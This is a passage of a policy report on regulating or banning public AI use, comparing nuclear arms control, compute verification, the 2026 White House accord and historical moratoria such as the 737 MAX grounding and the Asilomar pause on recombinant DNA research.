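Governments built nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas AI comes mainly from companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. They argue that this makes the spread of AI much harder to contain, since governments have no monopoly on the chips or the experts.

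The number of companies is a serious difficulty for a treaty but may be an advantage for a domestic rule, because companies have to obey the government where they operate, while nuclear-armed states have no higher authority to obey. The United States could not send inspectors to the Soviet Union without Soviet consent, but Congress can require a laboratory in San Francisco to admit them. This favours licensing over arms control, as long as the dangerous companies are within the government's jurisdiction.

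The two technologies also differ in how widely people agree about the danger. After August 1945, no government doubted that atomic bombs worked. Panda warns that AI may never have a comparable moment, because it could spread gradually, as electricity did, and outsiders might not learn of a breakthrough when it happens. President Truman apparently doubted that the Soviets had the bomb even after American aircraft had detected a Soviet test.

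Agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons wasn't enough to produce quick results. The Partial Test Ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force after 25. A Chatham House analysis suggests that durable rules for AI may emerge only in response to a crisis. Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan if the first one is irreversible. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit what they can do.

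### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced the most detailed nuclear-style proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the thesis of MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that anyone who built superintelligence with current methods would cause human extinction. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

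The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 total calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve a monitored run in writing. The two countries would form an executive council, with a technical body beneath it to adjust the limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

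These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two downloadable models from 2025, took four to five times the computation the draft would allow. They chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They also propose restricting research into more efficient training, because otherwise developers could build increasingly dangerous models each year without exceeding a fixed limit.

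MIRI's draft treaty would still allow the public to use existing models, and keeping current AI available is one of the proposal's stated aims. People could continue to use gpt-oss-120b, subject to the rules on large clusters, though training another model like it would require special permission. The treaty therefore offers little support for banning public use of chatbots, even though it is far more radical than such a ban in other respects.

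Scher and colleagues cite precedents for many of their provisions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made countries scrap warships they had already built, much as the draft sets its limit below what companies already do. A 1995 protocol prohibited lasers designed to blind people, a rare case of countries banning a weapon before it was widely used. The researchers acknowledge that precedents show only that such rules are feasible, not that they would work for AI. Blinding lasers, for instance, were worth little to the countries that gave them up, while superintelligence could seem worth a great deal to a country that thinks it can control it.

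One objection is that the treaty would require extensive surveillance, including tracking of AI researchers, and would give two governments enormous power over computing. The treaty's proponents reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and can be controlled at all, though the proponents doubt that anyone could control it soon. A reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away has much less reason to accept the surveillance now.

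The draft treaty would stay in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting its restrictions include years of success in solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that leaders lack the political will for such a treaty today and proposes starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information.

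### How inspectors would count chips

Enforcing a treaty on AI training requires tracking chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a basic version in which every advanced chip has a unique identifier and governments report where each one is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight later proposals and divide the work into three tasks. Inspectors must follow new chips from the factory, find chips already in use, and check what all of them are being used for.

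The first task is the easiest because so few factories make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips on the production line, and governments could halt production at a factory that refused to cooperate.

Checking what known chips do is harder but promising. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses visits, video inspections and a method that confirms a chip's location by timing its answer to a trusted server. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. Export control officials could use these methods first, which would test them before a treaty depended on them.

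Inspectors could check what the chips are computing by rerunning a sample of the work that a company has declared, or by measuring the power and network traffic of its machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust equipment inside the other's chips. If all these methods fail, inspectors can ask for the power to be cut and check that it stays off, but the owner then loses the legitimate uses of the chips as well.

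Finding hidden chips is the weakest part. Researchers at Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The table combines their findings about detection with an estimate of how long a hidden site would take to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 calculations if its chips ran at half their top speed.

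| H100 chips at the site | Power needed | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 months |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. So a government could break MIRI's limit within a month at a site that satellites would probably overlook. Whistleblowers or electricity records might still expose it. If the owner worked to conceal the site, inspectors couldn't rule out its existence even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

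A higher limit would be easier to enforce. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than six years to reach 10^26 calculations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. But better training methods reduce that advantage. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 calculations today would then need only 10^24 within about four years at the slowest rate, or little more than one year at the fastest. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

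The method also stops working once someone has trained a dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few are enough to run it. The United States removed bombers under START by cutting them up and leaving the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. Training, by contrast, leaves copies of the model file on many machines, and a government that deleted them all could not prove it.

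AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement: the United States and China would give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This requires no new technology and could work well for slowing the largest known projects, because human inspectors, unlike sensors, can ask questions. It would be less effective against a secret project elsewhere. IAEA inspectors had this problem in the late 1980s, when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme away from the material it had declared.

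Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Chatham House judges that China can't accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the American government prefers to shield its companies from any regulation. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other deeply, yet allowed intrusive inspections under START. But START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and by then both countries had lived with the danger of nuclear weapons for decades. If the faster estimates of AI progress are right, a treaty that took nine years to negotiate would set limits that had long been obsolete.

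### What the critics want instead

Critics of the nuclear comparison mostly want different rules rather than none. Chatham House suggested a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with audits, risk assessments and a gradual launch. AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary also names the FDA as a model, along with the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. It adds that a country's first nuclear bomb gives it a decisive advantage, while the benefits of AI grow gradually as it improves, so there is no single point at which to stop its spread.

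The critics have a good case against a treaty on the spread of AI, but their favourite alternative, the FDA's rule of approval before sale, would support keeping a particular model from the public. Applied to frontier models, the rule would withhold every model whose safeguards had not passed. It would put premise 3 into effect through licensing, without relying on the nuclear precedent.

Klyman and Piliero recommend limiting behaviour instead of technology. Their examples include a 1972 agreement that stopped American and Soviet ships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other, and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets through hacking. Such agreements can outlast a particular technology, but they bind governments, not criminals who have downloaded a model. Klyman and Piliero also recommend that rivals share safety technology, as the Americans did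 when they told the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a bomb. Sharing would help with safeguards whether or not a government banned public AI use.

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. It argues that the Baruch Plan failed because countries were unwilling to give up sovereignty, and concludes that an AI agreement should begin with measures that build trust, such as the satellite monitoring under SALT or outside audits of AI systems. It also argues that an international body should pay for beneficial uses of AI, so that every member benefits from staying.

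The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain is a more useful precedent for AI than the satellite monitoring used under SALT. Satellites built trust because missile silos are large and hard to move, unlike software. The treaty attracted 191 members partly because it offered them nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. A ban on public AI use would offer foreign countries nothing unless they also got access to safer systems or a share of the benefits from the restricted ones. Panda agrees that the bargain is worth studying, though he expects an equivalent for AI to be a "tall task". Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting also doubted that anyone could create a full equivalent of the nuclear regime, and preferred to begin with voluntary commitments, shared testing practices and narrow red lines.

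### The White House accord

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts had suggested a deal like those on nuclear arms, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared limits on AI to caps on missiles. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US use its existing dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and ways to verify them.

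What followed in the autumn was an agreement between the American president and six American companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI of every kind. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control:

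- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

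Mahmood rightly criticises the accord for leaving out autonomous weapons, including armed drones, and for failing to compel anyone to do anything. His complaint that it doesn't regulate AI agents that start cyberattacks is less fair, since the companies did agree to make sure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways. For a decision about public use, the more important omission is that none of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model when an auditor finds its controls inadequate. The outside audits could still give a regulator some of the evidence it needs to judge safeguards.

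No rival took part in the accord, so it isn't arms control. Mahmood puts America's lead over China at six to twelve months and reports that some American policymakers want to extend it to as much as two years before they negotiate. They expect China to accept a deal sooner if it fears a worse one later. Mahmood replies that past treaties on strategic weapons set equal limits for countries of roughly equal strength, unless the weaker one had concluded that it couldn't win.

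The Baruch Plan supports his reply. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union chose to build its own rather than accept controls while it was behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that unequal deals are possible, but the countries that gave up the most were mostly not competing with the superpowers. China is competing with the United States, so a larger American lead could make an agreement harder to reach.

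### What the precedent supports

The ban on private nuclear weapons does not by itself justify a ban on public use of general-purpose AI. The public would lose the benefits of these systems, and governments can't control software the way they control nuclear materials. The comparison does hold for a much narrower class of AI, such as a model that a developer has specialised to design pathogens. Ordinary people have hardly any legitimate use for such a model, and the state can still control who gets it if its weights have never left a secure laboratory. The same reasoning supports a ban on publishing the weights of a general-purpose model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, because people could still use the model as a hosted service.

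Nuclear power stations are a closer precedent than nuclear weapons for hosted general-purpose models. A licensed company secures the dangerous material, inspectors visit, and millions of people use the electricity without touching the fuel. Likewise, a chatbot's users never hold the weights. The comparison has a large flaw, because a chatbot's answer can itself be dangerous, whereas the electricity from a power station doesn't give its users material for a bomb. An AI licence therefore has to cover the model's outputs as well as the security of its weights. If the developer can't meet those terms, the regulator should refuse the licence, just as a nuclear regulator would refuse to let an unsafe reactor start. The refusal bans public use of that model until the developer fixes the fault.

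Limits agreed between rival countries are also a reasonable lesson from the nuclear age, but mainly for training future models. They would work best while chips are scarce and the largest training runs still need large, visible data centres. At a minimum, the American and Chinese governments would have to consent, and neither is close to doing so. A government worried about a model already on sale can't wait for their agreement, but it can act alone, as the United States did when it licensed its first private reactors in the 1950s, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

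## Earlier moratoria on dangerous technologies

Governments and scientists have halted several technologies because nobody yet knew how to make them safe enough. Some halts ended within months with a new safeguard in place, while one has lasted 50 years. The reasons for this difference matter when drafting a ban on public AI use, because premise 3 covers when to stop but not how to start again. The cases closest to "no adequate mitigation" involve nuclear waste, a faulty airliner and genetically engineered bacteria.

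### California's reactors

Spent fuel from a nuclear reactor stays radioactive for thousands of years. In the 1970s American power companies kept it in pools of water beside their reactors, expecting someone to reprocess it soon. That didn't happen, and the pools began to fill. In 1976 California's legislature barred the state's Energy Commission from approving new nuclear plants until it found "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" that the federal government had approved. The legislature exempted four reactors that companies were already building. Two of them, at Diablo Canyon, opened in 1985 and 1986 and still supply almost 9% of the electricity generated in the state.

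California was one of the first states to restrict new nuclear reactors, though Rhode Island had done so earlier, in 1974. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) names the lack of a federal waste site as a primary reason for the state laws, along with safety, cost overruns and public opposition.

Unlike California, the federal government did not treat the lack of a permanent disposal method for nuclear waste as a reason to stop approving reactors. In 1977 an environmental group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop licensing them until it had determined that such a method existed. The commission refused because work on disposal was making progress and companies could store the spent fuel in the meantime.

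Two power companies challenged California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it on economic grounds in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development* (1983). Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government, so a state moratorium based on safety would have been invalid, but states could still decide whether a power plant made economic sense. California argued that without a disposal site, storage pools for spent fuel might fill up and force reactors to close, making nuclear power an unreliable investment. The Court accepted this as the law's purpose and declined to investigate whether it was the real motive. Two justices agreed with the result but thought a state could also stop construction for safety reasons.

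So California could halt reactors because their waste might make them uneconomical, but not because it might make people ill. If Congress ever reserves AI safety for the federal government, an American state that bans an AI system could face a similar challenge, and the ban's survival might depend on the reason written into the law.

The condition for lifting the moratorium was clear, but nobody in California could meet it. In 1982 Congress passed a law to create permanent nuclear waste sites. The Senate's version would have declared that the law satisfied any requirement for an approved disposal technology, but the House removed that sentence. The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998 and chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site, but it never opened. *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications,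 confirms that the Energy Commission has never made the finding that would end the moratorium. The power companies that wanted new reactors couldn't build a national waste site, and the federal government lost little by leaving California's condition unmet.

According to the Department of Energy, Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions on new nuclear plants between 2016 and 2022. The country still had no permanent site for nuclear waste, so these restrictions ended because politicians had changed their minds about nuclear power.

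California also came close to relaxing its nuclear moratorium in 2026. As AI drove up demand for electricity and the state struggled to meet its climate goals, legislators considered a bill to allow newer types of reactor (Bloomberg Government, *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch*, 2026). By May, they had amended the bill to require a study instead (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). The final text gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess new reactors and recommend changes to the moratorium (GovBuddy, *AB 2647*, 2026).

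The new law also lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the moratorium. The bill's author complained that in 2021 the agencies had left new reactors out of their models of the state's future electricity supply because the law forbade building them. A moratorium that discourages research on the forbidden technology can persist because nobody gathers the evidence for changing it. A ban on public AI use should therefore state that research on the banned system may continue.

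### The grounding of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond if this happened again, and Boeing began to rewrite the software.

That December, FAA staff predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing left the software as it was, even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying in the meantime. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, called this gambling with the public's safety. It also doubted the assumption about pilots, because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in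 a simulator.

The FAA had a numerical estimate of residual risk, which AI regulators lack, and still made a bad decision. The estimate worked out at one crash every two years. The second crash came within four and a half months of the first, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down with 157 people on board. At the estimated rate, the chance of a second crash that soon was about one in six at most, and less for a fleet that was still small. One crash can't prove that an estimate was wrong, but a forecast that depends on people operating a safeguard reliably needs a test of whether they can.

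Within two days of the second crash, regulators in China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. On 12 March the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part recovered from the wreckage was in a position that allows MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to switch on. The FAA grounded the MAX that afternoon. The other regulators had acted on two similar-looking crashes of a new plane, while the FAA had waited for evidence of a shared cause.

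The FAA's order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded every MAX flown by an American airline or in American airspace. Planes already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, which let Boeing work on the problem. An airline that broke the order could lose its licence to operate.

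The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was to last until the agency's head decided that the emergency was over. The order didn't specify a fix, though people often describe it as if it did. The FAA worked out the actual conditions for lifting it after the agency and outside investigators had identified seven safety issues. Boeing then redesigned the software to use both of the plane's flight computers at the same time.

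The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps taken before the plane returned to service. Engineers tested how the new software behaved when parts failed, pilots from four airlines tried it to see how much work it gave them, and FAA staff audited the code and flew the plane. The public commented on the proposed changes. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped review the pilot training, and experts not involved in the original approval checked Boeing's fixes. The FAA lifted the grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but each existing plane stayed on the ground until its operator made the required changes.

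The outside checks were important because the FAA had lost credibility. In February 2019, between the crashes, its staff drafted a review of MCAS that found no breach of the rules. A developer that follows its own safety framework is in a similar position, since a product can satisfy a faulty framework and still be unsafe.

The grounding gave Boeing a strong incentive to fix the MAX, and engineers could reproduce the fault and check that the new software removed it. A suspension would give AI developers the same incentive, but they would find it harder to show that a fix worked, because a model's refusals can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. Even for the MAX, the condition for lifting the grounding covered only known faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes for inspection.

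### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Nobody knew whether bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus, for example, could escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

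No law backed the request, but scientists appear to have followed it. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. In a show of hands on the last day, an overwhelming majority of the scientists agreed that most of the research could go ahead with precautions.

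The main rule was that containment should match the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and filtered or burned the exhaust air.

Scientists also planned a new kind of safeguard, using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. These would reduce the damage if physical containment failed. Conference participants used their free time to hold workshops on making the bacteria and the DNA carriers to go with them. The closest AI equivalent is removing harmful material from a model's training data.

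Some experiments remained off limits until better containment existed. They included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The pause on most recombinant DNA research ended after seven months, although the research had not been proved safe. The organisers of the Asilomar conference admitted that the risks were extremely difficult to evaluate, so they recommended starting with strict standards and revising them with experience. The conference's rules became the model for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Asilomar Conference* (2018), an encyclopedia article. The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

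Asilomar is an encouraging precedent, but restraint was unusually easy there. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on public grants, and nobody was selling a product. The organisers invited mainly scientists who were doing or planning such research, along with experts on the hazards. These scientists were therefore judging their own work, much as AI developers do, and the public that would have suffered from an accident had no say in the decision.

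### Later pauses in biology

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two laboratories reported making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for research that might create a pandemic pathogen.

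The US government could end its 2014 pause on funding certain gain-of-function research just by writing a policy. It did so, but the dispute over safety continued. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new pause on federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a stricter policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write it. An AI ban that ends when a regulator publishes new rules could have the same problem, since publishing rules doesn't show that a model has become safer.

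Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on using the technique to produce children, but not on laboratory research. They suggested that it last about five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home.

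Governments never adopted a joint moratorium on heritable genome editing, but many already had their own bans. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions. Most families lose little from such bans, because parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

Mirror life doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune systems and spread with few natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had themselves worked towards making mirror cells. They thought the technology was at least a decade away, so researchers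 could give it up before anyone depended on it. A ban on a chatbot would come much later in its development, when millions of people already use it.

### Crops, ozone and germ weapons

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments blocked approvals, although no law imposed a halt. In June 1999, five of them declared that they would continue until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. Existing approvals remained valid. The EU adopted the rules in 2003 and then approved a type of sweetcorn.

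The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay". The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether Europe could regulate them. A country that bans foreign AI services would face different trade rules, but would still be wise to announce the ban openly and give reasons rather than leave applications undecided.

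The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful case, restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with partial cuts, and governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them, which the treaty helped to create. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, paid poorer countries to switch, and allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers until alternatives were ready. They have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances.

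The ban on CFCs was easier to enforce because they can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspections, so each government had only the others' word that they were complying, as with the nuclear test moratorium of 1958. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it thought they had little military use.

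### The cases side by side

The table includes two proposals that never became general moratoria and two permanent prohibitions, because they show what changes when there is no agreed way to enforce a halt or no plan to lift it.

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Enforcer | Lifting condition | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California reactors | Spent fuel with no permanent site | New nuclear plants in the state | State Energy Commission | A demonstrated, federally approved means of disposal | Since 1976 | Condition never met |
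| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes, 346 deaths | One type of plane | FAA and foreign regulators | End of the emergency, later a tested redesign and new training | 20 months in the US | Planes returned with new software |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own warning | Two types of experiment | None | An attempt to evaluate the hazards | 7 months | Containment rules replaced most of the pause |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Engineered bird flu, laboratory accidents | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | US funding agencies | A new review policy | 3 years | Special review replaced the pause |
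| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Fear of laboratory leaks | Federally funded "dangerous" research | US funding agencies | A stricter policy | Began May 2025 | Reopened a dispute from 2017 |
| Heritable genome editing | Birth of edited twins | Use to produce children | National authorities | About five years, then national decisions | Proposed 2019 | No joint moratorium, many national bans |
| EU modified crops | Public distrust, weak labelling rules | New approvals | Governments that blocked approvals | Rules on labelling and tracing | Over 5 years | Approvals resumed, WTO found undue delay |
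| Montreal Protocol | Damage to the ozone layer | CFCs and similar chemicals | National governments, with trade limits | None | Since 1989 | About 99% phased out |
| Biological weapons | Fear of germ warfare | Development and possession | No inspectorate | None | Since 1975 | Large secret Soviet breach |
| Mirror life | Scientists' own warning | Making mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders | Compelling evidence of safety | Proposed 2024 | No known attempt has succeeded |

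### Why famous cases mislead

The success rate in this table is a poor estimate of the odds that an AI moratorium would work, because people remember a moratorium when it caused a public fight, ended in scandal or became a model for later policy. If a few researchers quietly dropped a dangerous idea, there may be no record of it.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that societies have held back from technologies more often than most people assume. If so, the list of well-known cases leaves out examples of restraint. It may also include false successes, because a secret violation looks like compliance until someone exposes it. An observer in 1978 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

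It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that people avoided or delayed despite a strong temptation to use them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Hundreds of billions of dollars or more were at stake, but most of the benefit would have gone to society at large, and it wasn't clear that any company could have collected much of it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can charge customers directly, so they have more reason to resist a ban than a geoengineering company would have had.

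The same research suggests that norms are powerful when enforceable regulation supports them, and that respected scientists have the most influence early on. Berg's committee and the scientists who warned about mirror life both acted early. AI is already an enormous industry and many people's careers depend on it, so a warning from its leading scientists is less likely to be enough.

AI Impacts also found that blocking the use of a technology tends to slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as builders gained experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise costs and reduce the number of plants built. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, and the effect may be weaker for a developer that keeps using its model internally.

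### The conditions that recur, and whether public AI use meets them

The moratoria that achieved their purpose had several features in common. None of these features guarantees success, and the cases are too few and too varied to show which mattered most.

Earlier moratoria usually targeted a specific hazard. The FAA grounded one type of plane, and Berg's letter named two types of experiment. The 2025 order on "dangerous" research left much more to interpretation, which makes it harder for laboratories to know what they may do. A ban on public AI use is specific enough if it names an ability, such as giving novices substantial help with a known pathogen, but not if it only prohibits "unsafe AI."

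The earlier moratoria also had to stop only a few people. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and only some laboratories could recombine DNA. A ban on a hosted AI model would have to stop only one company, however many people use the model, but a ban on weights that people have already downloaded would have to stop everyone who has a copy.

Substitutes made earlier restrictions practical. Airlines could fly older planes, and refrigerator makers could buy other chemicals. People who lose access to one AI model can usually switch to another, but a ban on every chatbot would leave them without a substitute. The Montreal Protocol is evidence that substitutes needn't be ready when a ban begins, provided that someone can develop them and expects to profit.

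A testable condition for lifting a ban helps only if somebody can meet it and has a reason to try. Boeing could redesign its software and badly wanted to sell planes again. California's condition was just as testable, but it depended on a federal government that had little to lose. An AI developer that has neglected a known safeguard can fix the problem, as Boeing could. But when nobody knows how to make a safeguard, as with open weights that resist tampering, the ban could last as long as California's. In that case, the government should pay for the missing research.

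Regulators' incentives make this worse. AI Impacts observes that people blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. An official who can keep an AI ban in place by doing nothing therefore has little reason to end it. Italy avoided much of this problem when it banned ChatGPT by giving OpenAI a list of tasks and a deadline.

Finally, the authorities could see whether people obeyed. An airliner is hard to hide, as is a chatbot that a company sells to the public. But a downloaded model is even easier to hide than a secret weapons laboratory was without inspections.

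Withdrawing one hosted model because of one identified danger therefore meets most of the conditions and resembles the grounding of the 737 MAX, although the fix would be harder to test. A ban on all public AI use meets few of them, and even California's moratorium is a poor precedent. That law stopped companies from starting new reactors but exempted those already running or under construction. It somewhat supports withholding new models until a safeguard exists, but not switching off every model that people already use.

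## Proposed AI bans and when they would end

Since 2023, campaigners and legislators have proposed several bans on advanced AI. Most would stop companies from building more powerful systems but let the public keep using existing ones. These proposals are still useful to anyone drafting a ban on public use, which would need the same parts, including a definition of what it covers and a rule for ending it.

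### From six months to an open-ended ban

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly.

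No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July, and in December Google launched Gemini to compete with GPT-4. The letter may have had more effect on public debate. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, although the sudden success of ChatGPT would probably have forced governments to take notice anyway.

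The letter would have made a poor law. It is hard to test whether a new model is "more powerful than GPT-4", because it may be better at mathematics and worse at medicine. Laboratories could also have resumed training after six months even if nobody had written the safety rules that the pause was meant to allow time for.

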